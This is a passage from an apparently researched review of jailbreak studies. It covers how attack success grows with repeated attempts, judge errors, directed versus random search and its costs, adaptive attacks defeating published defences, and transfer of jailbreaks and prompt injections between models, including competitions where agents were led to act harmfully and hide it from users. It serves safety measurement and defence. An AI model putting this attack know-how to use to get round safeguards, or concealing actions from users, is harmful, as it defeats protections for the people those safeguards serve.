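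A simpler method, which treats the success rate observed on each request as exact, had an average error of 12.04 points. It counts a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable, although the true chance of success could easily be one in 500. SABER avoids this mistake by using the other requests to estimate how many such cases remain.

The growth rate can also change which attack looks more dangerous. One of the three attacks uses ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write jailbreaks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM did better than random spelling changes on a single attempt, but the spelling changes had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the spelling changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%. ADV-LLM's successes were probably concentrated on fewer requests, so retrying added less.

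SABER forecasts the results of further attempts on a given set of requests, whereas the tail forecasts in the previous section predict the worst of many new requests. The fitted α and β apply only to a particular combination of requests, attack, model and judge. The simple formula can also be inaccurate for very reliable models. β was often below 2 in Feng and colleagues' tests, but it is about 100 in the example above. Extending that example from 100 attempts to 1,000 with the simple formula gives 26% instead of the correct 21%. Feng and colleagues provide a correction, which replaces N with roughly N + β and recovers the 21%.

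### Requests, rewordings and samples

SABER treats each attempt as one random draw, but an attempt in a Best-of-N attack involves two. The attacker picks a random version of the request, and the model samples an answer. To see how much the version mattered, Hughes and colleagues sent successful versions another 100 times each. At temperature 1, these worked 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 15% on two Gemini models. At temperature 0, a version tended to work either nearly every time or almost never.

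The attack searches at random, but some of the jailbreaks it finds are repeatable, so Hughes and colleagues seem only half right to conclude that it exploits randomness and doesn't discover reliable jailbreaks. For more than half of the requests, 100 fresh versions all failed on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version that works 46% of the time is therefore much better than a typical one, and an attacker can save it.

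The distinction affects how far a given number of attempts goes. Imagine a request for which one rewording in 100 succeeds 10% of the time and the others never do. The average chance is again 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts can have very different results:

| How the attacker spends 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 rewording, 1,000 answers | 1% |
| 10 rewordings, 100 answers each | 10% |
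| 100 rewordings, 10 answers each | 48% |
| 1,000 rewordings, 1 answer each | 63% |

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, built a model that keeps these sources of variation apart. It borrows from the physics of particles trapped behind energy barriers, which escape more easily when it is hotter. The chance that one answer is harmful is

p = e^−(A + B/T)

with p capped at 1. A is a barrier that belongs to the request, B is an extra barrier that depends on the rewording, and T is the sampling temperature. Across requests, A follows a normal distribution. Across rewordings of one request, B follows an exponential distribution, whose average differs from request to request. Any remaining variation comes from sampling the answer. Five fitted numbers describe the whole pattern: an average and a spread for each barrier, and the correlation between them.

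Biroli tested this on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For two of them, the main experiment used 400 harmful requests, 100 variations of each and 300 answers to each variation. Most of the variations were made by adding random noise to the numbers that represent each token inside the model, which left the text itself unchanged. A check on one model that altered letters in the text instead gave different fitted numbers but the same general pattern.

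The model's internal state after reading an altered request, before it wrote anything, predicted well how risky the alteration was. In three of the five models, a linear formula applied to that state explained 67% to 76% of the variation in risk between alterations of the same request. So in those models, much of what looks like luck to the attacker is determined before the model starts its answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the formula explained only 19%, and the fitted barrier came mostly from the request itself.

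These experiments don't cover the rarest failures. Biroli set the noise so that a typical request failed on 1% to 5% of attempts, and didn't test any large commercial models.

### The dispute over the curve

The formula for p predicts only an approximate power law. A true power law has a constant exponent, so it forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Very hard requests are rarer here than in a Beta distribution, so the unbroken share falls more and more steeply on such a graph. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli measured an exponent that rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.63 at 300 and 0.89 at 3,000.

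Biroli then fitted both approaches to the first 100 variations and predicted the results up to 10,000. For the two models with the most data, the five-number model's estimate of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta distribution's was off by factors of about 1.6 and 1.9. SABER's good results are consistent with this, because SABER only had to extend the curve from 100 attempts to 1,000. A straight line approximates a gentle bend well over that distance, but gets worse further out.

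Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a more dramatic change. When they sampled answers to plain harmful requests, the unbroken share followed a power law. When they added text that an automated search had designed to weaken refusals, it could fall much faster:

share unbroken ≈ C × N^−ν × e^−μN

The value of μ depends on the hardest requests. If some requests have a chance of success arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If the added text gives every request at least a 0.1% chance per attempt, μ is about 0.001, and the exponential part dominates once N is well above 1,000. Halder and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed strongly from the power law, but a stronger model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to it even with the added text. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*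 reports broadly similar behaviour in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

Biroli attributes the exponential part to the limited number of requests in the tests. Any finite list has a hardest request. Once the attacker has broken nearly all the others, the unbroken share depends on that request alone, and the chance that a single request remains unbroken always falls exponentially with the number of attempts. With 400 requests and the more lenient of two judges, the curve became exponential after only about 100 attempts on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In random subsets of the requests, the change came later when the subset was larger, as it should if this explanation is right.

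The same account could explain why added text leads to exponential growth. A stronger attack makes the hardest request on the list easier, so the change comes early enough for an experiment to detect. However, Biroli didn't repeat the experiments of Halder and colleagues, and says that the barrier model doesn't describe attacks that refine their text step by step. A direct test would keep the attack fixed and add many more requests. The exponential part should move to larger N if it comes from the length of the list, but stay where it is if the attack gives every request a minimum chance of success.

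The exponential part is real for a particular list of requests, whichever side of the dispute is right. The dispute matters for predictions about untested requests.

### Reading the mix of failures from the curve

A developer can see how failures are spread across requests by plotting the share of requests still unbroken against the number of attempts, N, with logarithmic scales on both axes. If the share falls sharply once N passes one divided by the average success rate, the requests are about equally weak, as in Model A. If it hardly changes, the failures belong to a fixed set of requests, as in Model B. A long, gentle slope means that the requests vary enormously in weakness, and for a given average success rate, a gentler slope means that the failures are concentrated on fewer requests. Most of the curves in these studies have a long, gentle slope, so they lie between Models A and B.

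A flat stretch in the curve up to 10,000 attempts doesn't show whether a request never fails or fails once in a million attempts. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* uses a curve that levels off to describe how success grows for four kinds of attack, but it measures the attacker's computing resources instead of attempts, so the results are hard to compare.

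If the attacker uses a new wording every time, the curve also can't distinguish luck in the wording from luck in the sampling. The imaginary request with one good rewording in 100 would produce the same curve as a request with a 0.1% chance on every wording. Rerunning the successful wordings would tell the two apart, because they would work again 10% of the time in the first case and 0.1% of the time in the second.

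### Judge errors that look like rare successes

All these curves depend on a judge to label the answers, and each extra attempt gives it another chance to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. With 50 attempts per request, it would count 39.5% of the requests as broken even if the model never gave a harmful answer. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% would give a perfectly safe model the same curve as Model A, with an apparent ASR of 63% after 1,000 attempts.

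As with faulty answer keys, false alarms can outnumber the real failures of a very reliable model. Real judges can be much less accurate than those in these examples. Biroli had two automated judges label the same 12 million answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% as unsafe, while the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. In a separate run of 10,000 attempts per request, Biroli labelled 500 sampled answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. The results suggest that only 14% of Granite Guardian's flags were correct, compared with 79% of HarmBench's.

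Granite Guardian's false alarms also distorted the end of the curve. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 answers that it alone had flagged were harmful. Its mistakes gave each of these requests an apparent success rate of about 1.4% per attempt, enough for nearly all of them to be counted as broken within a few hundred attempts. Granite Guardian eventually flagged a harmful answer for every one of the 400 requests. When both judges had to agree, 39 requests had no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. The early exponential drop under Granite Guardian's labels therefore came largely from its errors. Other reports of such a drop could have the same problem, since added text that changes the style of the answers might also confuse a judge.

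Checking flagged answers by hand helps, but it can introduce the opposite error. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request as soon as the automated judge flagged an answer. If a person later rejected that answer, the request counted as unbroken, even if most of its 10,000 attempts were unused. This made the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off, wrongly suggesting that some requests could not be broken.

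Checking the flagged answers also doesn't recover successes that the judge missed. In Biroli's sample, 3 of the 96 answers that both judges had passed as safe were harmful. Both judges passed about 3.8 million answers in that run, so they may have missed more harmful answers than they caught.

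## How much more does a directed search find than random attempts?

A directed search usually finds jailbreaks sooner than random attempts, but the size of the advantage depends on what counts as an attempt. When both methods try the same number of attacks, the directed search ranges from moderately better to more than 20 times better. Some larger gaps come mostly from comparing a whole search, which may send dozens of queries, with a single query.

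An attacker can direct a search by choosing techniques that have worked before, adapting to the target's answers, or doing both, but a Best-of-N attack does neither.

*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains by learning from the target's responses when the number of attempts is fixed. The attacker is a language model that writes jailbreaks and is retrained after each batch of attempts according to how the target responded. With 120 samples for each harmful request, it had an average success rate of 72.4%, compared with 55.9% for Best-of-N. Success grows slowly with retries. If Best-of-N improved here at the rate that Hughes and colleagues' figures imply for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would need about eight times as many samples to reach 72.4%. This is only a rough estimate, because that rate comes from a different model and a different kind of attack.

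### Four attacks on three models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including privacy, cybersecurity and child safety. In three of the four types of attack, the attacker was an open-weight model without working refusals.

| Attack | How it works | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
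|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises | Six fixed transformations, such as encodings and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Persuasion | The attacker model rewrites the request once, in a more persuasive form | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Iterative rewriting | The attacker model revises the request after each refusal | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| Tree search | The attacker model writes several versions and develops the most promising ones | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

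The figures for static disguises are shares of 46,956 attempts per model (six for each request), while those for the other attacks are shares of requests. Iterative rewriting covered only about half of the requests, so its results are harder to compare with the rest.

During each attack, an automated scorer flagged answers that looked harmful. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed the flagged answers, and Franco counted a success only if at least four of them agreed. The absolute rates depend heavily on this rule. If all five had to agree, the combined rate for tree search and persuasion would fall from 5.8% to 1.4% on Opus 4.8, from 2.7% to 0.8% on Fable 5, and from 8.2% to 4.1% on Fable 5.1. Much of the drop comes from one strict judge, which confirmed only 20% of the flagged answers, compared with 58% to 67% for the other four.

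Franco has not had people check these results on a large scale. In a small sample that he read, about a fifth of the confirmed answers began like refusals or warnings and then supplied the harmful content anyway. The true rates could also be higher, because the judges evaluated only answers that the scorer had flagged.

### Subjects where the models broke most often

The successes clustered by subject. Franco divided the ten categories into 55 narrower subjects, and the worst of them had success rates several times the average:

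| Model | Average for tree search and persuasion | Worst subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.8% | phishing and ransomware (26.7%), exploit development (21.9%), evading age checks (19.8%) |
| Fable 5 | 2.7% | misinformation (21.7%) |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.2% | psychological manipulation (45.6%), white-collar crime (31.7%), violence or gore (27.6%) |

Picking the worst of 55 subjects exaggerates the differences a little, but they are too large to be luck. The smallest subject had 28 requests, or 56 attempts across the two attacks. Even with that few attempts, a rate of 45.6% would be practically impossible by chance if the true rate were 8.2%.

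The hotspots differ between models. For example, neither Fable model failed on any exploit-development request. An attacker therefore needs to know which model they are facing, and that knowledge helps only if their request falls within one of the model's weak subjects.

### Counting only the prompts that got an answer

Fable 5 had a low success rate under tree search largely because it often returned nothing. Across the two attacks, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply to 91% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76% and Fable 5 to 56%. When Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply, tree search had similar success rates on all three models (10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1). The success rates for persuasion still differed clearly, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively.

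Franco concludes that the models differ more in their resistance to persuasion than in their resistance to search. That may be right, but the adjusted rates aren't directly comparable because each model answered a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 gave no response to the most obviously harmful prompts, the ones it did answer would be less obviously harmful on average.

Some of the empty replies may have come from a filter outside the model, but an empty reply hinders an attacker whatever its cause. The unadjusted rates are therefore more useful for estimating how hard it is to get a harmful answer.

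### What the fifty-fold gap measures

Tree search's success rate on Opus 4.8 is 8.5%, 50 times the 0.17% for static disguises, and on Fable 5 the ratio is about 140. Franco treats this as a decisive win for adaptive attacks. However, a static disguise uses one query, while a tree search under Franco's settings could use at most 36 per request, with three rounds, up to four prompts kept in each round and three new versions of each prompt.

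Here is the comparison with more equal budgets, calculated from Franco's counts:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One static disguise | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| All six disguises, if no two broke the same request | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 36 static attempts, if every attempt had the same independent chance | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| One tree search, with up to 36 queries | 8.5% | 5.0% |

The figures for 36 static attempts are upper limits, because the chance of success varies greatly between requests. Real retries would mostly succeed on the same few requests. Tree searches may also have used fewer than 36 queries. The true advantage per query is therefore probably well above the 1.4-fold and 4-fold that the last two rows imply, but it is well below 50-fold and 140-fold.

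Persuasion offers a fairer comparison with static disguises because it also makes one attempt without feedback, although Franco groups it with the adaptive attacks. It succeeded about 18 times as often as a disguise on Opus 4.8 and 12 times as often on Fable 5. So a large part of the gap between adaptive attacks and disguises comes from what the attacker writes rather than from learning what the target refuses.

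The timing of the successes suggests the same conclusion. Slightly more than half of the successful tree searches on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 worked in the first round. In the standard version of this attack, the attacker model writes its first prompts before seeing any of the target's answers. The shares are approximate because Franco's totals for the rounds don't quite match his final counts of confirmed successes. On Fable 5.1, a full tree search succeeded on only about one percentage point more requests than a single persuasive rewrite.

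Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two models, so Fable 5.1's higher rates may partly reflect a better attacker. He also left out the extra filters, monitoring and account bans that commercial products add, which would make attacks less successful in practice.

### Random and expert combinations

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test of directed search. The researchers, from the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI, collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, most of them from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to test them) chose another 500. All these attacks were static.

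The researchers tested each combination on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. To save money, they used a funnel:

1. Try the combination on 8 requests from a domain, and drop it unless it works on at least 4.
2. Try it on 24 new requests, and drop it unless it works on at least half.
3. Try it on all 72 requests in the domain. If it works on at least 75%, it counts as a universal jailbreak.

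| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Expert rate ÷ random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

The red-teamer's advantage came entirely from prior experience, because the 500 combinations were not tailored to any particular model. These combinations used a small set of techniques that tend to help and left out others that were useless or counterproductive in the random pool. They were also more likely than the random ones to work in three or more domains.

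These failures were systematic, and ordinary use would hardly have revealed them. When the researchers sent each of the 72 chemistry requests to Grok 4.5 ten times without a jailbreak, none of the 720 answers counted as compliance. Even the random pool contained combinations that got it to comply with at least 54 of the same 72 requests. Grok 4.5 resembles Model B, the imaginary model that always fails on particular inputs, except that an attacker can turn almost any request into one of those inputs.

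The experts' combinations tended to work best on the same models and domains as the random ones. Across ten model-domain pairs (Grok and Gemini in five domains each), the two methods' average success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise makes attacks more effective against weaknesses that random search already reveals, but doesn't uncover different ones.

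The conclusion is reasonable for broad domains and useful to developers, who could run a quick random search to decide where to look harder. But ten pairs are a small sample, and an average for a whole domain can't show whether the same requests failed under both methods. Both methods also drew on the same 67 techniques, so neither could have found a weakness that requires a new technique.

The counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low. In a check against human labels, the automated evaluators missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If they missed successes at that rate throughout, a jailbreak would need to work on about 98% of requests to be recorded as working on 75%.

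### Two prices for one jailbreak

FAR.AI's headline prices are the total cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which comes to $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, also gives a price of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain alone. It says the $58 attack works in every domain, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

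An attacker who needs only one jailbreak would usually pay more than these averages. Timm and colleagues estimate that cost separately:

expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The correction matters because 63 variations on one idea are harder to find at random than 63 unrelated jailbreaks. The formula also counts the 103 attempts needed to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable. A sensible attacker would first try each candidate on 8 requests and make the other 95 attempts only with the promising ones.

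| Model | Expected cost with quick screening | Without screening |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 |

The ranges cover four domains and leave out biology, where the researchers found no universal jailbreak for either model. Using the target's answers to drop bad candidates early makes the search roughly 5 to 11 times cheaper. Even this simple method saves an attacker a lot of money when there are many candidates to test.

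These prices cover only the queries to the model, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They are more reliable for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would spend.

### When a search finds nothing

Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with their method, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. They calculate this using the "rule of three". After no successes in 1,000 random tries, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. With more than 100 million possible combinations, there could still be some 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

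The bound applies only to someone who picks random combinations of these techniques. It does not cover new techniques or adaptive attacks, which the researchers left out because they cost too much to run at this scale. FAR.AI's announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. According to F5 (2026), a security company, Amazon researchers had got the model to identify a few known software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and non-universal. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic had addressed it by the time access returned on July 1. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later, but its search for universal jailbreaks could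 easily have missed such a narrow weakness even if Anthropic had not addressed it.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 in any domain, with either random or expert combinations, yet more than a fifth of Franco's attempts to get the model's help with exploit development succeeded. FAR.AI's requests were probably harder, since its researchers selected half of them for technical detail with few innocent uses. Franco's attacker model also wrote a new prompt for every request, while a universal jailbreak has to work with little change on most requests in a domain. A model can therefore have many failures that an attacker can find one at a time, without having a universal jailbreak.

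### Defences that looked strong until someone adapted

A low success rate for static attacks can be very misleading when the developers of a defence knew those attacks in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others were meant to stop prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as an email.

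For each defence, the researchers chose a type of attack that they thought would work well, and let it improve by trial and error. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time:

- Two defences that use extra instructions to keep the model on its task had success rates as low as 1% against a standard set of static attacks. Adaptive search raised this to over 95%.
- A model trained to resist prompt injections went from 2% to 96%.
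- Of four filters that try to detect attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.
- A defence that compares two runs of the model failed 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge errors don't explain the results. But this comparison doesn't hold computing effort equal either. They deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break. When attacking the filters, they also gave the search program the filter's confidence score, which an outsider might not be able to see.

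The original near-zero rates were therefore poor evidence that few failures remained. They showed that the defences handled the attacks in the tests, some of which had also been used in training. This is like removing known bad inputs from the imaginary Model B and then testing it on much the same inputs.

People found failures that the automated search missed. On a selected set of cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a red-teaming contest broke every case. The contest had more than 500 participants, and a case counted as broken if any of them succeeded, so the result doesn't show that one person is a better attacker than one program.

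### What an attacker has to spend

Searches tailored to individual requests found residual failures in every model these studies attacked that way, but the number of queries needed depends on what the attacker wants. At Franco's success rates, an attacker who would accept any harmful answer would need about 12 tree searches on Opus 4.8 or 20 on Fable 5, which is at most about 420 or 720 queries. An attacker who wants the answer to one particular request is much less likely to succeed, because the same search failed on more than 90% of requests. More searching would work on some of these, but we can't tell from Franco's data how many.

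A universal jailbreak solves that problem for a whole domain, and the cost of finding one varies the most. It can be a few hundred dollars on a weakly defended model, while on well-defended systems most of the cost may be labour and access rather than queries. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports an automated search that found universal jailbreaks against filters that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed, using about $330 and $210 of queries respectively. People had previously attacked one of the two systems for over 3,700 hours, with only one full success. Random search failed completely, even against basic filters.

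These sums are far below FAR.AI's $14,200 bound, although the filters were older and the tests were different. A cost bound for random search can therefore be a very poor guide to the cost of a good adaptive search. But the low price understates the difficulty of the attack. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. Each attack also sent between 660,000 and 800,000 queries from accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary account would probably have been banned for so many blocked messages long before the search finished. Both companies have since added protections against the method.

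Newer filters may have made successful attacks even harder to find. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a check that takes little compute screens the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger filter. Anthropic reported that the system had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach it had tested, and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it.

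The latest models still fail under attack. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan updates as new models appear, gives the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, it is 1.4% on requests about chemical weapons and 2.9% on those about biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%.

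Gray Swan also ran a public contest that month, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to a range of models and broke them 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 participants succeeded, averaging about 133 breaks each. Skill probably explains part of this concentration, but some of the others may have given up after a few messages, and a person who finds one working attack can reuse it many times. An attacker with a working method can find each failure with far less effort than average, while a beginner might put in the same effort and find nothing.

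## Do different models fail on the same inputs?

Different models often fail on the same inputs, far more often than chance could explain. A deliberate attack that succeeds against a well-defended model often works on weaker ones too, but the reverse is uncommon. Models also make many of the same mistakes when no one is attacking them, although faults in the tests make this overlap look larger than it is.

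### How much overlap chance would produce

Two models that each fail on 0.1% of inputs would fail together only once in a million inputs if their failures were unrelated, as the first section explained. Shared weaknesses change that a great deal:

| How the two models fail | Inputs in a million that break both | Chance that an input that broke one also breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| At random, or on unrelated sets of inputs | 1 | 0.1% |
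| Each fails 10% of the time on the same 1% of inputs | 100 | 10% |
| Each always fails on the same 0.1% of inputs | 1,000 | 100% |

The middle row describes two copies of Model C, which fails some of the time on a few risky inputs. Each failure is still random, but the two copies fail together 100 times as often as unrelated models would because they share the same risky inputs. Transfer is therefore evidence that failures cluster on particular inputs, but not that they repeat every time. A lack of transfer is harder to interpret, because two copies of Model B with different bad inputs would rarely fail together even though all their failures are systematic.

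A high transfer rate also means little if the target fails easily anyway. If half of all attacks succeed against a model, a 50% transfer rate is no sign of a shared weakness. An inaccurate judge can also make attacks appear to transfer, because it makes the same mistakes about both models' answers. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) reports that the average measured attack success rate fell from 51% to 23% when a language-model judge replaced a list of refusal phrases.

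### Attacks from public competitions

Some of the best evidence on whether attacks on one model work on others comes from public competitions to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and about 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. The organisers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. Attacks that broke the more robust models were the most likely to work on other models, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition, so participants could not have tailored attacks to them.

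A later competition gives more exact figures. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 272,000 attempts at prompt injection by 464 people, using emails, web pages and code. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and also conceal it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models in the competition and two others:

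| Model that the attacks had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | at least 50% when rerun | 44% to 81% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | over 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

The attacks that broke Opus 4.5 worked on other models about as often as one might expect them to work again on Opus itself. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that such attacks exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weaker models rely on simpler tricks that stronger models resist.

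That is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite fair. In the main rounds, people broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. Those were probably among the easier ones, where other models would tend to fail under any attack. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model to use on another, which Dziemian and colleagues warn may inflate the measured transfer. This second problem doesn't apply to Gemini 3 Pro, which was tested only in the reruns, where 16% of the attacks worked on it.

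One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The models tested date from 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model, reports that the organisers have since held several more rounds, up to August 2026.

Timm and colleagues' leaderboard results fit this one-way pattern. The techniques that produced universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced none for the Claude and GPT models, including the older GPT-5.5.

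### Similar models share jailbreaks

Why an attack transfers to one model and not another is easier to study on open models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs, and sampled ten answers to each input from every model. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). They define two measures for each input and model:

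- **Jailbreak strength** is the average of the ten scores, so it is high only if the jailbreak works reliably.
- **Jailbreak success** is the highest of the ten scores, so one harmful answer is enough.

For each pair of models, they calculated how well a jailbreak's strength on the first model predicts its success on the second, where success means a top score of at least 0.5. The result is the chance that a jailbreak that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than one that failed. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect prediction would give 100%.

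They also measured how similarly two models represent text, using only harmless prompts:

1. Give both models the same 10,000 prompts. Record each model's internal state at the end of each prompt, about 80% of the way through its layers.
2. For every prompt, list the 100 other prompts with the closest internal states. Do this separately for each model.
3. Count the prompt-neighbour pairs that are in both models' lists, and divide by the number that are in at least one.

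If two models share 50 of every 100 neighbours, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Lists drawn at random would share about one neighbour in 100 and score about 0.005. The measure uses only the identity of the neighbours, so it can compare models of different sizes.

In every pair of highly similar models, strength on one model was a good predictor of success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so similarity seems sufficient but not necessary for it. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models were that large, and three of those were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Some of the predictive power may also come from techniques that work well, or badly, on every model.

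To test causation, Angell and colleagues used distillation to make models more alike. For three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model, the "student", on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep its safety training. The largest reported gain in similarity was between Gemma-2 27B and Qwen-2.5 14B, from 0.28 to 0.42, which is like sharing 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44.

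In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student now worked better on the teacher, both those in the fixed set and new ones that the researchers built against the student. The teacher had not changed. The jailbreaks transferred better because the student's weaknesses had moved closer to the teacher's, even though the student had never seen how the teacher answers a harmful request.

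This is good evidence that a model which imitates another's ordinary answers picks up some of its weaknesses. It is weaker evidence that similarity on the neighbour measure is the reason, because that similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, and transfer did not follow the same curve.

### Attacks that fail to transfer

Some attacks work on one model and almost no others. Groups led by Schaeffer and by Rando reported in 2024 that images designed to jailbreak one model that reads both pictures and text had little or no effect on other such models. Even images optimised against eight models at once did not transfer. This was puzzling because text jailbreaks often transfer.

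Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that an attack can transfer if it changes the input, but usually not if it changes a model's internal numbers. Their argument starts with two imaginary networks that always give the same output but store information internally in different coordinates:

1. An altered input affects both networks equally, because they compute the same function.
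2. A change to the internal numbers of one network points in an unrelated direction in the other, where the coordinates are different.
3. If the second network's coordinates are a random rotation of the first's, the change has on average only about √(2/(πH)) times as much effect there, where H is the number of internal dimensions. For H = 4,096 this is about 1.2%, and half of the time the effect is in the wrong direction.

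Real networks differ by more than a rotation, but the experimental results mostly fit this explanation. The researchers trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Attacks on the pixels worked nearly as well on the other classifiers as on the ones they were designed for, but attacks on the internal layers rarely transferred. Internal attacks on language models also failed to transfer between independently developed models, but they did transfer between 13 fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model, whose internal states were almost identical.

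The failed image jailbreaks fit this account if an image acts more like an internal change than like an input. In the models Gupta and colleagues studied, a separately trained adapter converts each image into numbers for the language model, and every adapter does this differently. When they skipped the adapter and optimised those numbers directly, the attacks transferred. They also built text jailbreaks against two of these models at a time. A single attack's success rate could range from 0% to 100% across the other 14 models.

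This finding supports Angell and colleagues' view that similar representations help attacks to transfer. It also shows that a weakness can be systematic yet specific to one model. But it offers little reassurance about attackers who can only enter text, because text attacks do transfer.

Franco found largely separate hotspots in three related Anthropic models, which is also evidence against a common set of failures. But his attacker wrote new prompts for each model, so the results show which subjects each model handled badly, not whether the same prompt would have made all three fail.

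### Maps of the failing regions

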